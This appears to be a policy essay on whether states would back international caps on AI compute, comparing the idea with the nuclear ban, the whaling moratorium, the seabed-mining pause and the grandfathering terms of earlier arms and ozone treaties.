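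Regional statements have the same emphasis. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments announced plans for a $60 billion African AI fund. In a July 2025 statement on AI, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia, called for wider access and defended each country's right to develop and regulate its own AI. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia, Togo and Kazakhstan. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

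A state that hopes to catch up may think a cap would lock in the current ranking, but that depends on the type of cap. If a cap let every country double its stock of compute each year, a country with 0.1% of the world total would still have 0.1% a decade later. A ceiling on training runs would instead let latecomers reach the same level as the leaders. If the ceiling were 10^25 FLOP, a country could reach it in a few months with a few thousand H100s, provided it could buy the chips. But the leaders would presumably keep the models they had already trained above the ceiling. The United States would still have Grok 4, trained with 50 times that much compute, and no other country could legally build its equal.

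The suspicion also has some history behind it. The US diffusion rule would have limited chip purchases by countries that had never agreed to it. India has refused for decades to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. An Indian diplomat could easily object to a cap on data centres on the same grounds.

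Dependence on the United States or China is another reason for these states not to push for caps. At a summit in June 2026, ten new partners, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan, joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other nations issued a joint statement backing a pro-growth approach to AI. A month later, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. None of this rules out support for a cap, and the Pax Silica declaration isn't binding. But Panama's ports and customs service are to run a pilot scheme to speed up chip shipments, and the United States has offered funding, which Panama's government would have to consider before calling for a cap.

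The larger of these countries would rather not choose between the United States and China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India, and finds that they delay, hedge and align selectively to keep their options open. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers to build some capacity of their own without cutting off valuable partnerships. A public campaign for a cap would annoy both Washington and Beijing, unless one of them had already accepted the idea.

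Kenya's government, like many others, also hopes to host a data centre. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* argues that middle powers are unlikely to win an independent place in the AI supply chain, and that developing economies are even less likely to. Still, even a slim chance of a data centre is something ministers can promote to the public, and a cap on construction would take it away.

Many governments may not have thought about pushing for caps. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that even advanced economies outside the leading group don't grasp how fast AI is moving. They have had the chance to propose caps. Tony Oweke, a former digital policy adviser to Kenya's UN mission, pointed out to Stokel-Walker that any member state can bring a resolution to the General Assembly at any time. The United States and China have both done so on AI, and a group of small states could do the same to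 propose talks on a compute cap.

### The nuclear weapons ban

Small states used that route against nuclear weapons. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led a campaign that won a General Assembly mandate for negotiations in 2016. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty came into force in January 2021, and *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) reports that 101 states support it.

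All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks. The United States, Britain and France said they never intended to join, and in 2020 Washington wrote to urge governments that had ratified the treaty to withdraw. None of the nine has joined or given up a weapon because of it. The members have made some progress among themselves. Their first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a consensus declaration and nine decisions. *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that they agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but not on how to fund it in the long run.

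Japan, South Korea, Australia and nearly all the non-nuclear members of NATO stayed away from the vote, like the nuclear-armed states. They have no nuclear weapons of their own but rely on American ones for protection. (The Netherlands, also a NATO member, took part and voted no.) For a compute cap, the equivalent would be countries that own no frontier chips but rely on American or Chinese AI services. There may be many of them, and the number is growing.

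But dependence doesn't always determine a state's position. Palau relies on the United States for its defence and much of its budget, yet it was one of the first states to ratify the nuclear ban.

### The whaling moratorium

The campaign against whaling changed much more. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Seychelles, which had no whaling industry, proposed the measure. Several richer countries that had given up commercial whaling, including the United States, Britain and Australia, supported it. The commission's membership had more than doubled in the few years before the vote. Most of the new members did not hunt whales, and conservation groups had encouraged some of them to join.

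Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted no. The commission's rules exempt members from a decision if they formally object in time, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all did. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to bar its boats from American fishing grounds, but kept killing whales under an exemption for scientific research. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006. Japan left the commission in 2019 and now hunts whales commercially in its own waters.

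Even so, the annual catch, excluding subsistence hunting, fell from more than 10,000 whales at the start of the 1980s to under about 2,000 since 1990. The ban wasn't the only cause, because many whale populations had collapsed and the industry was already shrinking. The United States also had something Japan valued more than whales.

A campaign for a compute cap would have neither advantage at present. No international body sets compute limits by majority vote, so states that favor a cap can't join one and outvote the states that own the compute. The industry is growing very fast, and the United States, which put pressure on Japan, now has most of the chips.

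### The deep-sea mining pause

Of the three cases, deep-sea mining is the most like AI, because the industry is new and expensive and nobody knows how much damage it would do. The International Seabed Authority, which has 171 member states plus the EU, controls mining on the seabed beyond national waters. Companies and governments want the nickel, cobalt and copper there for batteries and other technology.

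Pacific island countries began the campaign for a moratorium on seabed mining. Fiji announced a moratorium in 2019 and asked its neighbours to pause seabed mining in their own waters from 2020 to 2030 (Fijian Government, *Fiji Supports Moratorium on Deep Sea Mining*, 2022). In June 2022, Palau, Fiji and Samoa launched an alliance for a wider moratorium (RNZ, 2022). By July 2025, 38 countries were calling for a moratorium or pause (Common Dreams), and a year later 46 were (IISD, *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*).

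Supporters of a moratorium on deep-sea mining don't all want the same thing. In August 2026, Reitsma found that most wanted only a pause for research, a smaller group wanted a formal agreement, and France alone wanted a complete ban (*Movement towards a mining moratorium*, 2026). By November, Tuvalu and Panama were campaigning for a ban alongside France, according to *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (MiningMX, 2026).

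Some supporters of a pause have a stake in seabed mining. The seabed authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, and *What I'm watching for at this month's ISA meeting* (Southern Fried Science) discusses those linked to France, Germany and Britain, all of which have called for some form of pause. Brazil has given up its contract. Exploration contracts have earned little so far, which probably makes them easier to give up than a working data centre.

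Nauru and Tonga have little capital, but both became partners of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to mine the Pacific seabed, according to Geo365. Like a country that hopes to host somebody else's data centre, they have put up little money but would miss out on income if the industry never started.

African governments have split over whether to pause deep-sea mining. Kenya, Malawi, Madagascar, Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo back a pause, while South Africa, Nigeria, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have not joined them, according to Mining Focus Africa's *Six African Countries Push Back on Deep-Sea Mining*. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's absence is surprising, because it is a leading source of cobalt mined on land and a ban on seabed mining would protect its main export from competition. South Africa and Nigeria seem to want to keep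 their options open.

The African states also want a share of the proceeds. At the July 2026 session, South Africa, speaking for the African Group, joined China in asking for concrete rules on dividing the income from mining, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) says the scheme under discussion would give governments of the global South only token payments. (Greenpeace is campaigning for the moratorium, so it has a reason to stress this.) If the payments would be that small, these governments have little to lose by supporting a pause. By contrast, an offer of real access to compute could make poor countries less keen on a cap.

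The authority has neither adopted a moratorium nor authorised any commercial mining. It first needs mining rules, which its members adopt by consensus, so a few determined states can hold up mining by refusing to agree. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that talks on the rules will continue into 2027. China wants the rules finished. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, which governs seabed mining, and has started its own permit process. In 2026 its ocean agency, NOAA, found The Metals Company's application in ["substantial compliance"](S29) with the agency's regulations, but NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* listed no commercial permits as of 2 July.

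Delay holds up seabed mining, but it lets data centre construction continue, because nobody needs an international licence to build a data centre and governments would have to agree to stop it. The 46 countries that can hold up seabed mining without persuading China or the United States would therefore have very little effect on AI.

| Campaign | Who led | Support | What the holders did | What changed |
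|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | 122 votes to 1 | Stayed out | No holder disarmed; members agreed on help for victims |
| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | Seychelles, with former whaling states | 25 votes to 7 | Four objected; three countries still hunt commercially | Catches fell by more than 80% |
| Deep-sea mining pause | Palau, Fiji, Samoa, later France | 46 countries, no vote | Kept their contracts; the US began its own permit process | No moratorium, but no commercial mining authorised |

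### Likely pushers and likely bystanders

The states most likely to push for caps are small ones that have campaigned before against dangerous assets held by others. Palau, Fiji, Samoa, Vanuatu and Tuvalu have all joined the nuclear ban and support limits on seabed mining. They have no frontier compute, and they have long argued with larger countries about climate change, a risk they did little to create. Austria is also a good candidate because it helped lead the campaign for the nuclear ban and has no large AI industry to defend. This is a guess based on their records, since none of them has asked for a compute cap.

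Some other countries that took part in these campaigns are less free to act. Ireland helped lead the campaign for the nuclear ban, but its data centres now use about a fifth of its electricity, and it earns a great deal of tax from the companies that own them. A Costa Rican diplomat chaired the nuclear talks, and Panama is campaigning against seabed mining, but both countries have just joined Pax Silica. They and Kenya might accept a ceiling on training runs, but would find it much harder to support a freeze on new data centres.

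Most governments in Africa, South Asia and Latin America will probably neither push for caps nor oppose them for now. They have no chips to protect, but they have more urgent problems than superintelligence and would like better access to AI. Argentina and El Salvador are more enthusiastic about AI investment, which could lead them to oppose a cap even though it would strand few of their own assets.

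A compute cap might win a majority at the UN even if few states campaign for it. Six governments led the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty, and 122 voted for the treaty. That campaign took about four years from its first major conference, in Oslo in 2013, to the vote. At the same pace, a campaign that began in 2027 would produce a treaty in about 2031, and the countries with the chips could still refuse to sign it.

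## Do governments' positions in 2026 follow their investments?

As far as anyone can tell, governments' positions in 2026 follow their investments only loosely. The closest thing to a test was a joint call for tighter control of the most advanced AI, published on 21 September 2026 by leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Singapore, whose state funds and companies have large investments in AI. The United States and China, which have most of the world's compute, did not sign, and neither did most countries with almost none. The call is a weak test because its measures would cost chip owners very little, and because the countries that signed have much in common besides their investments.

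### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. They ask companies to treat testing models before release as mandatory and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

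The call does not propose a compute cap. The thresholds concern what a system can do, regardless of how many FLOP went into it, and crossing one would lead to a meeting. A government that wanted a cap would still have good reason to sign, because an institution that could verify standards might later verify a cap as well. But a government could also support the whole call while rejecting any limit on chips.

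Some signatories went a little further in their own statements. Støre said that development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that lets people keep control of it, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Five days before the launch, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had called for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). A cap is one way to set a pace, but there are others, such as making developers wait for test results.

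Even Anthony Aguirre, a prominent supporter of compute caps who runs the campaign group Future of Life Institute, did not ask for one that week. His *Keep the Future Human* proposes a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, but his response, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), included no figure for compute. In it, he urged every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

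### Who signed

The launch list has 22 names but only 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did von der Leyen, who does not lead a country. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and Aguirre gives 22, though he may have been counting leaders. The statement is open to new endorsements, so a country or two could have joined after the launch.

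The table sorts the 20 launch countries and some notable absentees by their public stake. Governments don't publish full accounts of their AI holdings, so the table relies on well-known funds, companies and national programmes. Several countries in the middle rows could reasonably go one row up or down.

| Public stake in AI compute | Signed at launch | Not on the launch list |
|---|---|---|
| State funds or state-owned companies with large AI holdings | Norway, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | China, Qatar, Saudi Arabia |
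| Some public money, such as shares, subsidies or supercomputers | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Spain | France, India, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| Mainly income from hosting data centres, or the hope of it | Bahrain, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, South Africa | Brazil, Malaysia |
| Little or none | Estonia, Latvia, Moldova, Türkiye | Austria, Fiji, Palau, Samoa and most other UN members |

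Countries with a stake were more likely to sign. If public investment made governments resist control of AI, most signatures should instead come from the bottom of the table. Suppose that 50 of the UN's 193 members have at least some stake, counting the hosts. Then 16 of those 50 signed, or about a third, compared with four of the other 143, or about 3%. The figure of 50 is a guess, but with 80 countries the shares would still be 20% and about 4%.

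Any link between owning chips and supporting controls could come from wealth and personal ties between leaders rather than from ownership itself. Rich countries are more likely to have sovereign funds and supercomputers, and to have officials who follow AI closely. Støre and Stubb also know these countries' leaders best. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson 2026) describes a club of Western presidents and prime ministers who recruited one another by text message. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes of Støre's message.

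A country's closeness to the organisers predicts its signature much better than its investments do. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries signed (Sweden and Lithuania did not), compared with 14 of the UN's other 185 members, or under 8%. EU members were also more likely to sign. Eight of the 27 signed in their own names, or 30%, compared with about 7% of countries outside the EU. The other 19 governments may have felt that von der Leyen had signed for them, so their absence is hard to interpret.

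This group was also very different from the coalitions that small states have built against other countries' weapons. Eleven of the 20 countries belong to NATO, most of whose members stayed away from the talks on banning nuclear weapons. Austria, Palau, Fiji and Samoa, whose records make them likely to push for a cap, were not on the launch list. They may not have heard about the call in time, or may have had other priorities that week. No Latin American leader signed, but Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI in his speech to the General Assembly the next day, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A missing signature therefore does not imply that a government opposes international rules.

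### Why three big investors signed

The United Arab Emirates is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that positions follow investments. It also depends on Washington for permission to buy the best chips. Yet its foreign minister signed a call for international oversight one day before President Trump rejected such oversight altogether at the UN.

The simplest explanation is that the call does not threaten what the Emirates own. A developer bears most of the cost of testing a model before release. The data centre's owner still collects rent during the testing, and the chips can serve other customers, so the stranded value in the payoff from a cap is close to zero. An institution that convenes states would also give a wealthy country that is not a superpower a say in decisions that American and Chinese companies now make without it.

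That explanation works less well for the Emirates' neighbours. Saudi Arabia owns an AI company, Humain, through its sovereign fund, and Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic. Both countries had about as little to fear from testing as Abu Dhabi did, but neither was on the list of signatories. Bahrain, which has put far less money into AI, signed. There are so few big state investors that one foreign minister's decision can change the top row of the table, and no statistical test could show much with so few cases.

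Norway's signature is less surprising, since mandatory testing is unlikely to cause a crash in the technology shares that its sovereign fund owns. Norway's leaders are also used to tension between the country's financial interests and its diplomacy. Norway has long kept its fund's investments separate from its diplomacy on climate change, where it argues for limits on emissions while selling oil and gas.

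Singapore is a small trading state that usually favours international rules, and its prime minister signed in person. Its support is not automatic, since it abstained when other small states voted to ban nuclear weapons. A call for testing and shared standards suits a country that wants to be a trusted place to do business in AI, but Singapore's signature is very weak evidence of how it would respond to a cap that closed data centres.

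### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Macron of France gathered governments and companies in support of a second statement. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first governments to sign. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), ten companies and four civil society groups joined them, and the list remained open. All of these governments except France had also signed in September.

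The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse in cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. They will publish evaluation results, except for anything sensitive, in a standard format in a shared public repository. They also accept independent evaluation overseen by national authorities. Like the September call, the declaration does not address chips or training runs.

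France's signature shows that its absence from the September call meant little. France had already arranged a UN Security Council session on AI for 23 September, two days after the call, and Macron was discussing regulation with Carney around the time Støre was collecting names. Britain was also absent, but Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI while Britain chairs the G20. At least two of the six big AI powers that Stanciuc names as absent were therefore pursuing plans of their own.

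Paris was a slightly better test than September, because some of the signatories would have to pay for the evaluations they promised, which take staff time and can delay a product. France has a public stake in the AI developer Mistral, which signed along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Of the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute, only Microsoft was among the first signatories. But the sums are tiny next to the cost of idle chips, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a French safety group, CeSIA, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

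The official French text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification in a list of areas where the participants want quick results. The official Canadian version has the same list without verification. The difference may be just an editing slip, but it would matter in a treaty. A cap would depend on inspectors being able to check what happens inside data centres, so governments with something to hide there would have a reason to care whether verification is included.

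### The United States

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle the growth of AI, which he described as bigger than the industrial revolution, and compared people who warn about it with those who warned about global warming. He had earlier called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

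The US government's own investments do little to explain this. Its most direct claim on AI compute is the 25% it takes from sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders, so the government has probably earned little from the arrangement so far. If public money were the main reason to resist control, the United States should have been less opposed to it than the Emirates.

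Private money is a more plausible reason for the US position. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and leaders who backed the September call told Zeff and colleagues that Washington is reluctant to address the risks of a technology that is driving American growth and share prices. Those leaders disagree with Washington, but Trump's own remarks about growth are consistent with their account. He has also made clear that he doesn't believe in the danger. Almost any theory would predict that a government that sees almost no risk and has a booming industry would oppose strict limits, so we can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the belief in this case.

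Company leaders' positions do not always follow their investments either. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote an essay on 12 September urging developers to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported him, while Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, thought the fears were overblown. Amodei, Altman and Musk were more open to restraint than their own government, although their companies had spent enormous sums on compute. They may simply be worried, but a slowdown binding all their companies would also reduce what each spends on the race, whereas Nvidia earns more when developers build faster.

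In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China voted in favour, as did many American allies and many poor countries with no compute, so the votes did not follow investments. The panel studies AI and has no power to limit it, which made it easy to vote yes. The General Assembly has never voted on a compute cap.

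### China, and the two Trump–Xi meetings

China did not sign in September either, but it has taken a softer line than the United States. It does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Since the September call also asks UN members to build on existing international mechanisms, China might have been able to sign it without changing its policy. But a text from a group of Western leaders may have had little appeal in Beijing, which is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

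The United States objected more strongly than China, even though the Chinese state is more deeply involved in its AI industry. This is the reverse of what public investment alone would suggest. China's openness may be strategic, since it has far less compute than the United States and could gain from rules that hold the leader back. It may also be only rhetorical, because China gives up nothing by supporting UN oversight in general as long as Washington blocks it, and nobody has asked Beijing to accept a particular limit on its chips.

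Trump and Xi Jinping met for three days in Washington in late September, and on 26 September both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Five days earlier, the September call, which neither government had joined, had asked governments, among other things, to report serious incidents to each other. The channel is close to what the call requested, but it covers only the United States and China.

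They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview he argued that American AI companies must keep their lead over China, and said this competition would not affect the new agreement. Earlier that week the Commerce Department had issued its new limits on Chinese use of advanced chips abroad.

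The United States and China can agree on how armies use AI and on whom to call when something goes wrong, while competing as hard as ever over compute. Neither agreement requires either country to give up any chips. The American export controls do limit compute, but only China's, so a government that supports them has not thereby accepted a cap on its own. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs as their main unresolved issue.

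### What governments did after signing

Plans to build compute are more informative than statements because the plans eventually cost money. On 12 November, three days after signing in Paris, Norway agreed to explore closer cooperation on AI with Britain. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists compute infrastructure first, including commercial hosting for the two countries' national compute, with testing and international governance further down. The statement isn't binding, but it shows what the ministers wanted to do next.

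The following day, EU leaders met in Dublin to discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling the risks, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). The European Commission, whose president had called for pacing in September, also has a programme to help fund "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models.

The government of a country with a few percent of the world's compute could sincerely want a limit that applies to everybody and keep building until there is one, so it would be too harsh to call this hypocrisy. Cancelling its own data centres would not make anyone much safer, and it would make the country more dependent on American and Chinese ones. The building does suggest that these governments don't expect a strict cap on total compute soon, because such a cap could leave much of what they are about to pay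 for unused. That inference fails if they expect to be allowed to keep whatever is finished before the cap takes effect, because the prospect of a cap would then be a reason to build faster.

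## What exemptions did invested states win in earlier treaties?

Governments that expect a cap to spare whatever they finish in time have some precedent. Treaties often include grandfathering, which means exempting or favouring what existed, or was under way, before a rule's cut-off date. Japan kept a new battleship in 1922, and the Soviet Union got permission to finish its chemical plants in 1987. Five states kept their nuclear weapons under a 1968 treaty, and in 1982 a few countries and mining companies won first claim to parts of the deep seabed. The treaty texts show what each of them got, but it is harder to tell whether they would have stayed out without these terms.

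### A battleship for Japan

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading into a naval race that none of them wanted to pay for. On 12 November 1921, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three scrap every capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) they were building, along with many older ones, and start no new ones for ten years. The United States would give up 15 unfinished ships on which it had already spent about $330 million.

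Hughes wanted the three fleets to end up in the ratio 10:10:6. He explained how his government had calculated it in a telegram, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. It had taken each navy's existing strength and added part-built ships according to how complete they were, so each navy got credit for ships it was about to scrap. By that count Japan's share would have been nearer 5, and Hughes thought 6 was generous.

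Britain seems to have seen the advantage in this. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, it formally ordered four huge ships, known as G3s, a few weeks before the conference, and the Treasury had no intention of paying for them. The ships existed mainly on paper, but they later counted towards the tonnage Britain gave up.

A dispute over one ship, the *Mutsu*, nearly defeated the plan. The *Mutsu* weighed 33,800 tons, about 11% of the battle fleet that Japan eventually kept, and was one of only two Japanese ships of the latest design. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as launched but unfinished. Japanese newspapers insisted that it was already in commission, according to *The Naval Ratio*, a November 1921 cable in Papers Past. Japanese schoolchildren had reportedly donated towards its cost. Another cable in Papers Past reported in December that Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who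 led the Japanese delegation, pleaded to keep the ship because of the intense feeling about it at home.

The talks had stalled by 30 November. On 12 December Hughes began meeting privately with Kato and Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation. He told them that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States would have to finish two more of its own modern ships and Britain would have to build too. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing to match them, because its newest ship, the *Hood*, had been designed before the battle of Jutland in 1916, which taught navies a lot about armour. He asked for two G3s. Hughes refused to allow anything above 35,000 tons, and on 14 December Balfour settled for two new ships of that size.

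The treaty's text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists by name the ships that each country could keep. Compared with Hughes's opening plan, the main changes were these:

| Country | Newest ship under Hughes's plan | Added because of the *Mutsu* | Older ships given up in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Nagato* | *Mutsu* | *Settsu* |
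| United States | *Maryland* | Two ships of the *West Virginia* class, already under construction | *North Dakota*, *Delaware* |
| Britain | *Hood* | Two ships not yet begun | *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax*, *Centurion* |

Japan had asked for one ship, but the three navies ended up with eight top-class battleships instead of the three Hughes had planned. Total tonnage changed much less, because each country scrapped older ships to make room. The American fleet grew by 5%, from 500,650 to 525,850 tons, while Britain's shrank slightly because its two new ships replaced four old ones. The long-run ceilings also rose by 5%, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, which kept the ratio Hughes wanted.

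Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons in May 1922 that Britain had been ready to accept the original plan and was building two ships only because of the *Mutsu* (Hansard 1922). That is probably true, but it was also convenient for Britain, which was the only one of the three that could start new battleships during the ten-year holiday.

The concession also encouraged France to ask for more. The day after the three countries announced their deal, France claimed the right to build ten battleships of 35,000 tons each, though The Spectator (1921) was unsure whether the claim was serious. The treaty gave France 175,000 tons, enough for five such ships.

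A second exemption attracted less attention but arguably did more to undermine the treaty's purpose. Each country could convert two of the ships it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers, "in order to effect economy". These could weigh up to 33,000 tons, although the normal limit for a carrier was 27,000. The United States converted the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. In 1922 carriers seemed a harmless use for spare hulls, and the treaty classed the existing ones as experimental. Nineteen years later the *Akagi* and the *Kaga* helped to attack Pearl Harbor.

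The limit on battleships held for as long as the treaty lasted. By December 1922 Japan had stopped work on four capital ships and partly dismantled eleven, according to Papers Past's *Naval Armaments*. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the treaty ended in 1936. The larger gap was that countries could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as they liked, which Salmond (1922) pointed out in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report as New Zealand's delegate. They built many cruisers until a 1930 treaty limited those too.

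### The Soviet Union's unfinished plants

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% and later by another 30%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Using a base year is a form of grandfathering, since the countries that produced most in 1986 got the largest allowances.

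Using 1986 as the base year for allowances suited countries whose plants were already running. The Soviet Union's five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 included CFC plants that it had not finished, and those plants would not have counted toward its allowance.

The solution was Article 2(6) of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. A country could add a new plant's output to its 1986 baseline if:

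- the plant was under construction, or under contract, before 16 September 1987;
- national legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987;
- the country completed it by 31 December 1990;
- the extra output did not push the country's annual consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

Developing countries that already had a grace period could not use the clause, and any country that used it had to notify the treaty's secretariat.

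The article never mentions the Soviet Union, but its terms suggest that country. Few market economies pass laws about individual chemical plants, and the completion date was the last day of the Soviet plan. Delegates adopted the protocol on 16 September 1987. If that had been the only cutoff, a government that saw the talks going well over the summer could have rushed to sign contracts. The exemption also required a law passed by the end of 1986, which a government could not add after the fact.

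For the Soviet population of about 280 million, the ceiling of half a kilogram per person came to 140,000 tonnes a year. The protocol counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so the ceiling did not cover Soviet exports. Americans were then using more than a kilogram each, which made the Soviet request easier to defend as catching up.

The exemption was also temporary, because the extra output was added to the baseline that the cuts applied to. A plant that added 10,000 tonnes in 1990 would have supported roughly 5,000 tonnes by the end of the decade. The other compromises did more harm to the ozone layer. The United States had asked for a cut of 95% by the end of the century, but the protocol required only 50%.

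In June 1990, six months before the Soviet Union's deadline for finishing its plants, representatives of 60 countries met in London to renegotiate the protocol because, Gallagher explains, the 1987 terms had failed to halt the loss of ozone. They agreed to phase out CFCs altogether by 2000, and a later meeting brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries. These changes meant that the Soviet Union would soon have to close the plants it had won the right to complete.

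Russia inherited the plants and missed the deadline. Foreign donors eventually agreed to compensate its producers for shutting down, adding to $10 million already available from an international environmental fund, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. The head of the UN Environment Programme said the closures would remove half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals. It is unclear how much of that capacity dated from the 1987 exemption. Russia's economy had also collapsed, so the exemption was not the only reason it needed money.

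Despite all this, the protocol worked. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre counted 170 member states and described the treatment of ozone depletion as, by most accounts, an unqualified success. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, help with the cost.

### Five nuclear-weapon states

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (UNODA) has a much blunter rule. Under Article IX(3), members may keep nuclear weapons only if they had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Article I bars these members from giving the weapons to anyone or helping others build them.

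Five states qualified as nuclear-weapon states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China was the last of them to test, in October 1964, more than two years before the cut-off of 1 January 1967, and no other state narrowly missed that date. Because the cut-off fell 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, no government could qualify by rushing to test.

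The criterion was hard to fake because a nuclear explosion shows up on other countries' instruments, whereas a weapons programme can stay hidden for years. Israel, by most accounts, could have assembled a crude bomb by the middle of 1967, but it had not openly tested one, so it would not have qualified under a later cutoff date either. India called the device it exploded in 1974 peaceful, but the phrase "other nuclear explosive device" had already ruled out that argument.

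France and China stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, then joined as nuclear-weapon states with the same privileges as the three that had been members from the start. They did not have to ask for this status, and they held it even before they joined. These terms were generous to holdouts, but they also let both countries join without giving up their weapons.

Other states got several promises in return. Article IV recognised their right to civilian nuclear energy and committed members to sharing the technology for it. Article V offered them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals, but these benefits never materialised. Article VI obliged all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The treaty would initially run for 25 years, after which members would decide whether to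 keep it. The UN General Assembly endorsed it by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to a reprint of the text, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969).

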